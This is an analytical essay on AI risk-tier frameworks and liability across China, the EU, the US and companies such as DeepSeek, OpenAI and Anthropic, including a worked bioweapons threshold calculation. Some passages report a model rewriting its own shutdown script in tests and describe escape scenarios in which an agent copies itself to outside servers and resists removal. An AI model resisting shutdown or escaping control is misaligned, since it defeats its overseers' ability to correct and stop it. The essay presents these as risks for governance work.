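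TC260 places these dangers in three categories. A model that evades its safeguards is an inherent risk, an agent that attacks a network on its own initiative while pursuing a legitimate task is an application risk, and an AI that escapes human control altogether is a derivative risk. An agent's escape could involve all three within hours, so an authority that assigns each category to a different office would need to decide beforehand which office leads.

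None of this is binding law. The official announcement, 网信中国's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), states that TC260 organised the drafting under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's main internet and AI regulator. Wen calls the framework a benchmark that regulators may use when supervising companies. The guidance can quickly turn into firmer rules. Four months after version 1.0, TC260 published a draft plan of the technical standards needed to implement it, and by October 2025 some of those standards, on labelling AI-generated content, were in effect. Ten days after version 2.0, TC260 invited organisations to help draft a formal standard on grading. Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn such guidance into binding standards much faster than the United States does. Companies therefore take a considerable risk if they treat the framework as optional.

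### Levels by capability

The EU classifies general-purpose AI (GPAI) models separately from the systems built on them. Models with systemic risk form one legal class, which the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) divides further. Under the code, a developer defines "systemic risk tiers" for each of the four main risks, such as cyberattacks or loss of control. The tiers must be measurable and based on the model's capabilities, although the developer may also consider the model's behavioural tendencies or estimates of the risk. At least one tier must be above the level the model has reached.

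For cyberattacks, a developer might define three tiers. A model in the lowest can explain known software flaws, one in the middle can write working attacks on them, and one in the highest can find new flaws and break into well-defended systems unaided. If the developer's current model is in the middle tier, the highest meets the requirement to include a tier not yet reached. This requirement is useful for early warning, since a developer whose model had already reached its top tier would have no higher tier to watch for. A weakness is that each developer writes its own tiers, so one company's third tier may correspond to another's second, and the EU's AI Office has to compare them case by case.

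The Frontier AI Risk Management Framework sets a yellow line that serves as an early warning and a red line that marks an intolerable risk. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a Chinese research institute, and Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, first published it in July 2025. Below the yellow line, a developer may release a model in the ordinary way and keep monitoring it. Between the lines, the developer needs stronger protections and should control who has access. Above the red line, the developer should suspend deployment or development. Whether a model has crossed the red line depends on the setting and the source of the threat as well as the model's capability, so a dangerous capability is not enough on its own.

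The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels, High and Critical. A High capability could make existing routes to severe harm worse, and a Critical one could open new routes. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. A model at the High level needs sufficient safeguards before release, and one at the Critical level also needs them during development.

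The framework applies these levels to biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. It lists autonomous replication and undermining safeguards only as research categories, without High or Critical levels. A government using OpenAI's levels to warn of loss of control would therefore have had to track self-improvement and cybersecurity instead.

The Chinese developer DeepSeek published its own risk levels on 3 December 2026. Its policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control, and assigns a model a separate level in each area. *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026) gives the most detailed account, and *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (Yicai Global, 2026) covers the main points in English.

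| Level | Capability in the risk area | Conditions for releasing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The model passes the applicable safety assessment |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, but below frontier models | Analysis against red lines, strict protections and approval by the ethics committee |
| L3 | At or above frontier models | As for L2, and the analysis must show a documented safety margin below the red line |

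DeepSeek assesses open-weight release separately from use through its website or programming interface. According to 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, this is because DeepSeek's own servers carry filters that do not come with the weights, and its control over users weakens once they have downloaded a model. Before releasing any model openly, DeepSeek therefore tests it without those filters. According to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), Concordia AI found that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of tests without the filters and 12% with them.

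If DeepSeek judges the remaining risk unacceptable, it does not proceed with the release. It may pause, substitute another version or remove the dangerous capability, as 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策 明确高风险模型开源红线* (2026) reports. The ethics committee has at least seven members from DeepSeek's own teams, including product and operations, and may invite outside experts. This gives safety and legal staff a formal say, but the decision stays with people whose employer benefits from the release. Neither the policy nor OpenAI's framework gives an outsider a veto.

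### Fixed lines and moving lines

OpenAI's High and Critical levels are absolute. A model reaches them when it can do a certain thing, regardless of how many others can do it too. DeepSeek's levels are relative to other models. Suppose the strongest open-weight model scores 60 out of 100 on a test of hacking and the best frontier model scores 80. A new DeepSeek model that scores 65 is L2 and needs the committee's approval. If, a week earlier, a rival had released an open-weight model that scores 70, the same DeepSeek model would be L1 because it would no longer outscore the strongest open-weight model.

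The argument for such a system is about marginal risk, the risk a release adds to what already exists. A criminal who can download the model that scores 70 gains little from another that scores 65. Withholding the weaker model would deprive researchers and small companies of it and protect almost nobody. A relative level is also much easier to measure, because the developer runs the same tests on two models and compares the results. To set an absolute level, the developer has to work out which score corresponds to a real danger.

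Total risk can still rise when every release passes. For example, a rule might allow any release that adds at most 2 percentage points to the yearly chance of a major cyberattack. If that chance starts at 5%, ten releases that each add the full amount bring it to 25%. DeepSeek's L1 works differently, because a model in that level is by definition weaker than one already available. Under L1, the rise comes from whoever releases the strongest model. Every other developer may then release models up to that level of capability under the lighter L1 rules, whether or not the stronger model was carefully reviewed. If many developers adopted the same policy, the least cautious of them would in effect set the standard for the rest.

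*AI Safety in China*, Concordia AI's newsletter (Wagner and Lindblad), carried an August 2026 update to the company's Frontier AI Risk Monitor, with a headline reporting that the monitor's risk indices had risen "severalfold". The rise suggests that "no worse than what is available" has become a weaker assurance than it was. However, the indices describe models and do not measure harm in the world, so they cannot show that relative rules caused any damage.

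DeepSeek has partly anticipated the objection. 程 reports that its risk estimates record a model's marginal and cumulative contributions, along with the severity, likelihood and uncertainty of each harm. L2 and L3 models also undergo an analysis against red lines, and ChinaTechNews notes that DeepSeek takes its red-line categories from version 2.0 of the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI framework. The relative levels thus decide how much scrutiny a model gets, while the red lines can stop its release. The main gap is that DeepSeek does not require a red-line analysis for L1 models. If the strongest open-weight model has crossed a red line, a slightly weaker one may have crossed it too. DeepSeek could close the gap by extending the analysis to L1 models whenever the strongest open-weight model is near a red line.

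The marginal-risk argument is strongest for misuse, because an attacker needs only one good tool and will normally choose the best available. It is much weaker for loss of control, because every running copy of a dangerous model adds to the risk. A well-behaved model that scores 70 does nothing to reduce the harm from 10,000 copies of a model that scores 65 and tends to resist shutdown. Comparing capabilities misses much of this risk, so a regulator should ask for a fixed limit on such tendencies. DeepSeek tests its models' tendencies but bases its risk levels on comparisons of capability.

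As the field advances, more models cross the same absolute line, until the level no longer distinguishes between them. An absolute level may also lead a company to restrict something that a competitor gives away. OpenAI's framework allows the company to relax its own requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, provided OpenAI says so publicly and judges that relaxing them does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. The EU code also makes a relative exception, under which a developer need not apply the code's security measures to a model that is less capable than some open-weight model. This exception makes sense for theft, because a thief has little reason to steal a model that is worse than one available for free.

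Fixing the date of the baseline is one way to keep the convenience of comparison without the drift. OpenAI does this for biological and chemical weapons, rating a model High if it gives a novice meaningful help compared with the tools available in 2021. Later releases by other companies do not change that baseline. A regulator could do the same by naming a particular model, keeping a copy for testing and allowing a newer one to replace it only after a review of the total risk. The drawback is that some releases would face scrutiny even though they add nothing to what criminals can already get. That extra scrutiny seems justified for biological weapons and loss of control, but probably not for minor fraud.

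### One coding agent in a hospital

In a hypothetical example, a hospital's IT department uses a coding agent to maintain its appointment system. The agent writes and tests programs and can read patient records, but a technician approves each change. The agent runs on a new model that DeepSeek is about to release as open weights. In cyberattack tests, the model is better than any existing open-weight model but worse than the best frontier models. In the other three risk areas, it is weaker than the strongest open-weight model.

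The agent is probably minimal-risk under the EU's levels by use. Annex III lists systems that triage emergency patients as high-risk, and product law makes medical software high-risk if it needs an outside safety check, but neither category covers maintaining an appointment system. Annex III's entry on critical infrastructure includes digital networks, road traffic and electricity, but not hospitals. Separately, if the underlying model has systemic risk and DeepSeek follows the code of practice, the model will also have a tier for cyberattacks, which is unrelated to the hospital.

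China's framework gives a higher rating. The medical setting and the agent's ability to plan and carry out tasks raise the risk level, while its use in a single hospital lowers it. A health regulator might reasonably settle on "considerable", the middle of the five levels. A hospital in China could also consult an industry guideline that Xinhua's website and its partners published in June 2026. It requires human review of high-risk operations, strict isolation of patients' data and a licensed doctor's judgement on treatment. Its levels also run from L1 to L5, but they measure how well a product is protected, so an L3 product is safer than an L1 product. DeepSeek's levels run in the opposite direction, and a buyer who confused the two scales could choose the more dangerous product.

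At DeepSeek, the model is L2 for cyberattacks and L1 in the other areas, so the committee must approve the release of its weights. Its levels would be the same even if everybody used it for something harmless, such as writing video games.

The schemes differ even more when the circumstances change. The table takes each change separately.

| Change | EU level by use | China's grade | DeepSeek's level for cyberattacks |
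|---|---|---|---|
| The hospital lets the agent rank emergency patients | Rises to high-risk | Probably rises, because the scenario is more critical | Stays at L2 |
| Four hundred hospitals adopt the agent | Stays minimal | Probably rises, because of scale | Stays at L2 |
| The agent may change live systems without a technician's approval | Stays minimal | May rise, if the regulator counts autonomy | Stays at L2 |
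| A rival first releases a stronger open-weight model | Stays minimal | Stays the same | Falls to L1 |
| The model matches the best frontier models at hacking | Stays minimal, though its tier under the code may rise | Probably rises, because of the level of intelligence | Rises to L3 |

No single change affects all three schemes. Removing the technician's approval is probably the change most likely to harm patients, since one mistaken command could then delete a day's appointments before anyone noticed. But it does not change the EU or DeepSeek levels. The EU's list is not based on an agent's permissions, and DeepSeek cannot know what permissions a hospital will grant after it downloads the weights.

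A health regulator could deal with this by using two risk levels, one for the model and one for its use. It would take the model's level from the developer or an outside evaluator, and set the level for the use based on the setting, the scale and the agent's permissions. The stricter level would apply. The appointment agent would start with the precautions for a model that is good at hacking, and the hospital would have to reassess it before letting it work without the technician.

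## Setting the line between one level and the next

A regulator that wants an absolute level must first work out which test result corresponds to a danger that society will not accept. It can do this in five steps:

1. State the risk that society will bear, as a severity and a likelihood.
2. Model how AI could cause the harm.
3. Choose an indicator for the part of the process that AI affects most.
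4. Set the threshold, which is the value of the indicator at which the risk reaches the stated limit.
5. Name the safeguard due when a model crosses the threshold, and how well it must work.

Company frameworks mostly start at the third step, with a capability that sounds dangerous. The resulting line may be in a sensible place, but nobody can tell how much risk it allows.

### How much risk is tolerable

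Nuclear regulators set numerical limits on risk, which Behrens and Özcan compare across several countries in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*. In the United States, operators must show that the risk of reactor failure is below 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year, and that the risk of a large radioactive release is below 1 in a million. France has a stricter limit for reactor failure. In aviation, US and European guidance is that a technical failure that would destroy an airliner should happen less than about once per billion flight hours.

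A limit on the risk from each reactor lets the total risk grow as more are built. A hundred reactors that each just met the US limit would together have a failure about once a century. A limit per AI model has the same problem, and developers release new models much faster than utilities build reactors. A regulator should therefore set the limit for society as a whole and then work out each developer's share.

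The limit applies to residual risk, which is the risk that remains after the safeguards are in place. Britain's nuclear regulator relies less on fixed numbers and more on a rule that operators must make this risk "as low as reasonably practicable". An operator has to keep adding protections until it can show that the next one would cost far too much for the risk it removes. Under a numerical limit alone, a company can stop once it meets the number, even if another cheap measure would halve the risk. But the British rule requires the regulator to judge every site individually, so its staff must understand the technology about as well as the operator does. The two approaches work well together, with a number setting the maximum risk and the British rule requiring operators to reduce it further where practicable.

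### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a government will tolerate one catastrophic biological attack in 1,000 years, or 0.001 a year, and intelligence agencies expect five serious attempts each year. Then:

permitted chance of success per attempt = 0.001 ÷ 5 = 0.0002

That is 1 in 5,000. The next step is to model an attempt. The attackers must obtain materials, which 5% manage, then produce the pathogen, and then release it effectively, which 4% of those who get that far manage. AI mainly helps with production. If *p* is the chance that production succeeds, the chance for the whole attempt is

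0.05 × *p* × 0.04 = 0.002*p*

and it stays within the limit as long as *p* is no more than 0.1. A suitable indicator would be the share of novices who can complete a harmless laboratory task of similar difficulty with the model's help. The threshold is 10%.

Now suppose that 40% of novices complete the task with an unprotected model, and 2% without AI. The model is well over the line, so it needs a safeguard. If filters stop a share *s* of attackers from getting help, the success rate is 0.4(1 − *s*) + 0.02*s*, which falls to 10% when *s* is about 79%. The developer must therefore show that its filters would stop about four in five determined attackers.

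If the filters actually stop 90%, the residual risk is one catastrophe in about 1,700 years, which is within the limit. Under the British rule, the developer would still have to consider better filters. Suppose filters that stop 95% would reduce the risk to one catastrophe in about 2,600 years. If a catastrophe costs $1 trillion, the improvement is worth about $190 million a year, so the developer should buy it if it costs $20 million.

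The least reliable number in the calculation is probably the estimate of five attempts, because attackers do not disclose their attempts. If that estimate is ten times too high or too low, the result changes completely.

| Serious attempts per year | Permitted chance per attempt | Threshold for the indicator |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.002 | 100%, so no model can exceed it |
| 5 | 0.0002 | 10% |
| 50 | 0.00002 | 1% |

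With 50 attempts a year, the threshold is lower than the 2% that novices achieve without AI. No filter could then bring the risk within the limit, so the government would have to reduce it another way, such as by controlling the materials. If the regulator assumed five attempts a year and there were 50, a model exactly at the 10% threshold would allow a catastrophe about once a century instead of once in 1,000 years.

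AI may increase the number of attempts, because more people will try something that looks feasible. A regulator should therefore recalculate the line regularly. It should not leave the estimate of attempts to developers, who know little about terrorist groups.

### What the Oxford convening left open

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative brought together experts from government, industry, academia and civil society to discuss this kind of calculation. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) records what they agreed on and what they left open.

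The memo recommends setting levels with numbers wherever the evidence allows, with scenarios where numbers fail, and with capability tests where scenarios fail too. Cyberattacks are a good candidate for numbers because minor attacks will probably come before major ones, and existing reporting systems will record many of them. For loss of control, possible outcomes vary so widely that an estimate of severity may mean little. Where a scenario is used, the complete scenario defines the top level, and partial versions define the lower ones. For an agent that escapes its developer, a lower level might begin when it copies itself to an outside server in a test, and a higher one when it can also pay for the server and resist removal. Such levels show a regulator how far a danger has developed, but not how likely it is.

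They also discussed two ways of attaching safeguards to a level. With a risk budget, the developer can choose any mix of safeguards that brings the risk below the limit, so it has a reason to find cheaper ones. Alternatively, the regulator can mandate particular safeguards regardless of cost. The memo suggests that mandates may be better while the science is immature or if regulators do not trust companies to balance cost against risk. The worked example supports mandates for now. A developer with a risk budget could pass by assuming 0.5 attempts a year instead of five, and an inspector would find it hard to prove the assumption wrong. An inspector could much more easily check whether the developer has installed a required protection against theft of its model.

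Another debate was over whether risk levels should account for a model's benefits. A model that speeds up medical research might justify some extra risk, but its benefits are diffuse and hard to compare with deaths from an attack. The memo concludes that risk levels should focus on harm until measurement improves. Behrens and Özcan's comparison offers a partial answer. Government agencies in other dangerous industries weigh a technology's benefits when they define acceptable risk. A regulator could do the same for AI and count the benefits once, when it sets the limit. If companies could count them again at every release, they would always have an argument for exceeding the limit.

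Because every measurement has some error, the memo also recommends a safety buffer, which should be larger for less certain measurements and for higher levels. In the example, if 5 of 100 volunteers complete the laboratory task, the true rate could be as high as 11%, so a cautious regulator would treat that result as a possible crossing of the 10% line. Buffers are hard to size. Anthropic's first policy had a sixfold buffer for growth in scale, but in 2024 the company reported that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish that buffer, and that its methods could not predict one with confidence.

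### How far companies have come

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them, and governance. On each criterion, a framework gets 0% if it does not mention the matter and 100% if it meets the highest standard. A commitment worded "we will" scores higher than one worded "we may consider". One researcher first scored governance and another scored the other three groups, then two more checked all the scores for consistency.

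The group on analysis and evaluation covers most of the five steps. A good framework would state the maximum risk the company accepts, set measurable thresholds for danger and for the strength of safeguards, explain why the two together keep the risk below the maximum, and commit the company to stop if it cannot meet those thresholds.

| Company | Overall score | Risk analysis and evaluation |
|---|---|---|
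| Anthropic | 34% | 21% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 28% |
| G42 | 24% | 18% |
| Meta | 21% | 27% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 21% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 13% |
| Amazon | 18% | 16% |
| xAI | 16% | 21% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 11% |
| Magic | 11% | 14% |
| Naver | 10% | 7% |
| Cohere | 8% | 5% |

A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54% overall but only 39% on analysis and evaluation, the lowest score of the four groups of criteria. Companies with weak frameworks could therefore improve them a good deal by copying their rivals, but nobody yet has a good model for setting thresholds.

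The most serious gap is at the first step, setting a risk tolerance, where Meta scored 22%, OpenAI 16%, xAI 13% and almost all the others below 10%. Several companies describe the harm they want to prevent. xAI, for example, names more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism. But none of the twelve combines the harm with a probability, so an outsider cannot begin the division in the worked example. Google DeepMind declines to set a tolerance for risks from misaligned models because it regards its thresholds for those risks as exploratory.

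Scores for indicators are somewhat better. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta each scored 50% for thresholds stated in words, but eight of the twelve companies scored 10% or less for numerical thresholds. Many frameworks use phrases such as "meaningful uplift" without defining how much uplift is meaningful. OpenAI has one of the few numerical thresholds. Its threshold for AI self-improvement is met when a generation's worth of progress takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. No company scored above 10% for numerical targets for safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for attempts to get round the filters. Ten of the twelve scored 10% or less for tracking outside changes, such as attackers becoming more skilled.

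These scores measure what companies have written, which they may not follow. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, although its framework promised to share evaluation results. A framework can also score well even if its threshold is far too high. SaferAI, where the researchers worked, had helped write the framework of G42, which ranked third. The finding on tolerance is more reliable than the ranking, because anyone can check whether a framework states a probability.

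Legal penalties may discourage developers from setting precise thresholds. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, so writing "below 1%" creates a legal risk that writing "appropriately low" mostly avoids. If regulators want numbers, they will probably have to require them from every developer.

### Who should set the line

Developers have drawn most of the lines between risk levels so far. They know their models best and can change a test when it stops working. But they also lose money when a line is strict, and Caputo and colleagues expect the pressure to cut corners to be greatest for the most capable systems, which pose the most risk. The public has reason to object to lines that developers set alone, just as neighbours of a chemical plant would not accept a safety limit chosen only by its owner.

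Regulators have the authority to decide how much risk the public should bear, and can bind every company at once. According to Behrens and Özcan, government agencies commonly define the acceptable risk in the nuclear, food, pharmaceutical and aviation industries, and companies must prove that they stay within it. But AI regulators have less experience and fewer specialists, and a threshold in legislation could be out of date before it takes effect.

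A standards body can revise a technical document faster than a legislature can amend a law. But it has no mandate to decide how many deaths are tolerable, and it draws many of its experts from the companies whose products it covers.

Governments, standards bodies and developers each suit a different part of the calculation. A legislature or regulator should state the tolerable risk. A standards body could then turn it into indicators and thresholds, using government estimates of the threat, and the developer would have to prove that its model and safeguards comply. The Oxford experts did not settle on an exact division, but they agreed that the current mix of companies, governments and outside evaluators is probably not the best.

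### Anthropic's retreat from fixed thresholds

Anthropic has tried harder than most companies to keep to limits it set for itself. Its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, dates from September 2023. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts the original commitment to pause development and deployment if the company could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a promise "not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. Stelling and colleagues scored this version.

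Version 3.0, of 24 February 2026, gave up that promise. Anthropic (2026) offered three reasons.

The thresholds turned out to be ambiguous. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that it was high either. Anthropic then supported a laboratory trial, which also gave ambiguous results. Such trials take so long that stronger models are available by the time they finish.

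Governments had also moved slowly. Anthropic had hoped that they and other companies would act once a model crossed a threshold, but the results were too uncertain to make a strong case, and politicians had turned their attention to competitiveness and growth.

Finally, a company acting alone might be unable to meet the requirements at the higher levels. Anthropic cited a report by RAND, a US research organisation, which judged that defending against top-priority operations by the most capable states was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies.

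Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) argues that if one developer pauses while others continue with weak protections, the least careful developers set the pace, and the one that paused can no longer do useful safety research. The policy therefore separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic promises to follow the stricter industry recommendations only when it is confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. It also publishes a safety roadmap of non-binding goals and a risk report every three to six months.

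Ambiguity alone is a weak reason to abandon a fixed line. Anthropic had dealt with it before by applying stricter protections when in doubt, as in May 2025, and says this was feasible at reasonable cost. The argument about competition is stronger, because attackers can go to whichever model has the weakest filters. But every developer can make the same argument, and if they all do, none will stop. Anthropic also acknowledges that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen". The version 3.4 policy puts some limits on the argument. If comparison with rivals plays a major role in a decision to proceed, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company's public mission, must both approve the risk report.

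In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi objects that Anthropic is "basically giving up on hard commitments" and now relies on arguments that it finds reasonable itself. He credits the company for admitting this openly instead of quietly breaking its promise later. Losing hard commitments is especially serious for early warning, because without a line that obliges someone to act, no single release seems like a clear reason to stop.

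Anthropic has kept its capability thresholds, but it has revised the policy four times since February. In version 3.1, in April, it stated more clearly that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks that appropriate. In version 3.3, in May, it changed the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. It publishes the dates of these changes and marked-up copies, so outsiders can at least see when a threshold changes.

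The threshold for automated AI research includes a number but still requires a lot of judgement. One way to meet it is for Anthropic to observe or expect AI progress at twice the earlier rate, with automation plausibly responsible for much of the increase. If the combined effect of more computing power and better algorithms used to grow ninefold a year, doubling the rate would mean two years of growth in one, or 81-fold (9 × 9).

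METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed this early-warning threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from METR's public findings that the company had crossed it. On 10 November, Anthropic announced in an amendment to its share prospectus that it had met the threshold. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), the company based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

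The announcement therefore came almost four months after the date of the models that METR examined. Outsiders also have trouble checking the judgement. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers.

Crossing the threshold does not oblige Anthropic to stop. Under version 3.4, it must obtain an outside review of any heavily redacted risk report that covers a model above the line, and it plans stronger security and closer monitoring of its development work. On 30 November the company nevertheless delayed its next frontier model by six weeks to work on protections. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he was ready to extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January" (CyberScoop, *Anthropic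 announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, 2026). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he also called for a law requiring risk assessments, outside testing and speed limits on AI that improves itself. Such a law would address much of Anthropic's argument about competition, because its domestic rivals would have to stop at the same line.

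## Dividing duties and rights among the participants

A threshold has little effect unless particular people must test whether a model has crossed it, install the safeguards and pay if the safeguards fail. These duties are hard to assign for AI because a model often passes through several companies. One trains it, another adapts it and a third uses it to serve customers, and each may assume that the others have checked it.

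### Principles that conflict

A legislature can give a duty to whoever sees the risk best, whoever can reduce it most cheaply, whoever profits from the AI or whoever can afford to pay for the damage. All of these are reasonable choices, but they are often different companies.

Suppose a firm with twelve employees adapts a model for a bank, and each year there is a 1% chance that a fault in the adaptation causes €50 million in damage. The expected cost is €500,000 a year. A yearly test that would find the fault costs the firm €20,000, because the firm knows what it changed. The same test would cost the bank €150,000 and the original developer €2 million, because the developer would have to study how each of its customers had changed the model. The firm understands the risk best and can reduce it most cheaply, so it should run the test.

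But the firm owns only €1 million. If the damage occurs, the firm goes bankrupt and loses that million, so its own expected loss is only €10,000 a year. It saves money by skipping a test whose benefit to society is 25 times its cost. Economists call such a company "judgment-proof". Making the bank liable would help, since the bank can pay and would insist on the test, though it might not be able to tell a good test from a bad one. Compulsory insurance would help too, but insurers have little data for setting a premium. The law could also require the test, but the regulator would then need inspectors who can check it.

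Profit is a weaker guide to who should hold which duties. In *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), Maria Basso of the World Economic Forum argues that companies supplying the underlying technology share responsibility because they have an interest in its use. But the original developer may earn the most and know nothing about the bank. Its profits are a good reason to make it help pay for compensation or supervision, but not to make it run checks that others can do better.

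China Youth Daily's *最高法发布首部涉人工智能司法裁判规则文件* (2026) reports that Li Jian, who heads the intellectual property division of China's Supreme People's Court, said liability in copyright cases should match a party's duty of care and its ability to control the AI. But the developer of an open-weight model has full control of it the day before release and almost none the day after. If a court looks only at the day of the harm, the developer will usually seem blameless.

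It makes sense to separate the duty to prevent harm from the duty to compensate for it. The party that can see and reduce a risk should have to prevent it. A party that can pay should compensate the victims first and then recover the money from whoever was at fault.

### High-risk systems in the EU

The EU's AI Act places most preventive duties on developers. Before selling a high-risk system, a developer must manage its risks, check the quality of its training data, write technical documentation, and build in event logs and a way for people to oversee the system. It must also complete a conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the Act's requirements. For most listed uses, the developer performs this assessment itself. After the sale, it must keep monitoring the system and correct any faults.

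Deployers have lighter duties. They must follow the instructions, assign trained people with the power to intervene, and keep the logs for at least six months. A deployer with reason to think the system endangers people's health, safety or rights must stop using it and tell the developer and the authority. Before using AI to score loan applicants, a bank must also assess the effects on their fundamental rights.

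This division fits what each party can observe, but some safeguards depend on both parties. For example, a developer can provide a button that overrides a loan decision, but the bank decides whether its employee has ten seconds or ten minutes to review each case.

Under Article 25, a deployer or another company takes on the developer's duties if it does any of the following:

- puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system;
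- substantially modifies a high-risk system, in a way that the developer's original assessment did not plan for;
- changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk.

A bank that buys a general chatbot to answer questions about opening hours, and then uses it to score loan applicants, becomes the developer of a high-risk system without writing any code. The company that built the chatbot must normally give the bank the information and technical access it needs to comply. But the company is exempt if it clearly specified that the chatbot must not be turned into a high-risk system. A line in the terms of use can therefore leave the bank with all of the developer's duties and little of the information it needs to meet them.

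*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus, postponed the high-risk rules. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, they now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in areas such as employment, education and essential services, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Credit assessment belongs to the earlier group, as the National Law Review notes, so banks have 16 more months to comply.

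Missing technical standards were one reason for the delay. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing on the timetable that its research service updated in October 2026. By then, the bodies had published only one of the standards, on quality management. Member states were also late. 高 reports that by March 2026 only eight had told the Commission which office would be their single contact point, although the deadline was August 2025.

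The delay is understandable, because companies cannot easily comply with requirements that nobody has yet turned into standards, but its effects may last well beyond 2027. A system already on the market when the rules start is exempt from them unless its design later changes significantly. A bank that buys a loan-scoring system in November 2027 could therefore use it for years without the new duties applying.

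The Act's transparency rules did start on 2 August 2026, and they divide duties more clearly. The developer of an image generator must embed a machine-readable mark in its output. A shop that uses cameras to read customers' emotions and choose advertisements for them must put up a notice. Each of these duties falls on the only party that can easily carry it out.

### General-purpose models in the EU

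Article 53 requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation for the EU's AI Office, give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limits, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training data. Article 55 also requires developers of models with systemic risk to test the models (including with simulated attacks), assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models and their hardware from intruders.

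Developers of open-weight models do not have to provide the documentation if the licence is free and open and they publish the model's weights, architecture and instructions for use. This exemption does not cover models with systemic risk. A company building on a smaller open model may therefore have to rely on whatever the developer chose to publish about the model's weaknesses.

### Developers in California and New York, service providers in China

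California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act put nearly all their duties, such as publishing a safety framework, on large developers. Neither law gives duties to a hospital or bank that uses a frontier model, or to the cloud company that runs it. RAISE takes effect on 1 January 2027. It closely follows the California law but creates an AI office within New York's Department of Financial Services and allows fines of up to $3 million for repeated violations.

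The main advantage of placing duties on developers is that a small office can supervise a handful of companies that have money and expertise, instead of many thousands of users. This works well for dangers that arise in training, such as a model's ability to design a pathogen, but badly for dangers that arise from the permissions an agent is given. A developer can test whether an agent follows malicious instructions, but only the deployer decides whether that agent can move money.

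China's Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, put the duties on the company that offers a service to the public in mainland China. This provider must use lawful training data, label generated images and videos, protect users' information and handle their complaints. If the service produces illegal content, the provider must stop it, correct the model (for example, by further training) and report to the authorities.

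Users benefit because they know where to complain. But a travel app that rents its model from another company cannot retrain it. The Measures also count a company that offers a model through a programming interface as a service provider, so both companies have duties. However, the Measures do not divide the work between them. The rules largely exclude developers that only publish weights and companies that use AI only internally.

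In China Daily's *AI governance calls for effective legislation* (2026), the legal scholars Zhi Zhenfeng and Dai Xin call for legislation that clearly defines the responsibilities of developers, service providers and users. China has no general AI law yet, so its courts have to decide who is liable.

### Who pays for harm

On 7 September 2026 China's Supreme People's Court issued guidance for judges on AI disputes, *关于依法审理涉人工智能纠纷案件的意见* (2026). Under Article 3, a company is liable for harm from AI only if it was at fault, unless another law provides otherwise. Judges should consider how autonomous and transparent the AI was, how large the risk was, what the developer or service provider did to prevent harm, and how well the user could foresee and control it. They should also consider how open and closed models differ. Zhao explains in *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes* that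 the document creates no new law but carries considerable practical authority.

Sun Haoliang, a law professor, writes in Legal Daily's *规则转译* (2026) that self-driving cars and other physical AI products fall under product liability, where a victim need not prove the maker's fault, while generative AI in principle falls under the fault rule. In his view, even risky medical and financial uses only raise the provider's duty of care, because generative AI mainly produces information and does not directly injure anyone. This is Sun's reading of the text, which does not itself declare that generative software always requires fault. His reasoning suits a chatbot but not an agent that can make payments or delete files. Judges may eventually have to decide whether the fault rule or product liability should apply to such agents.

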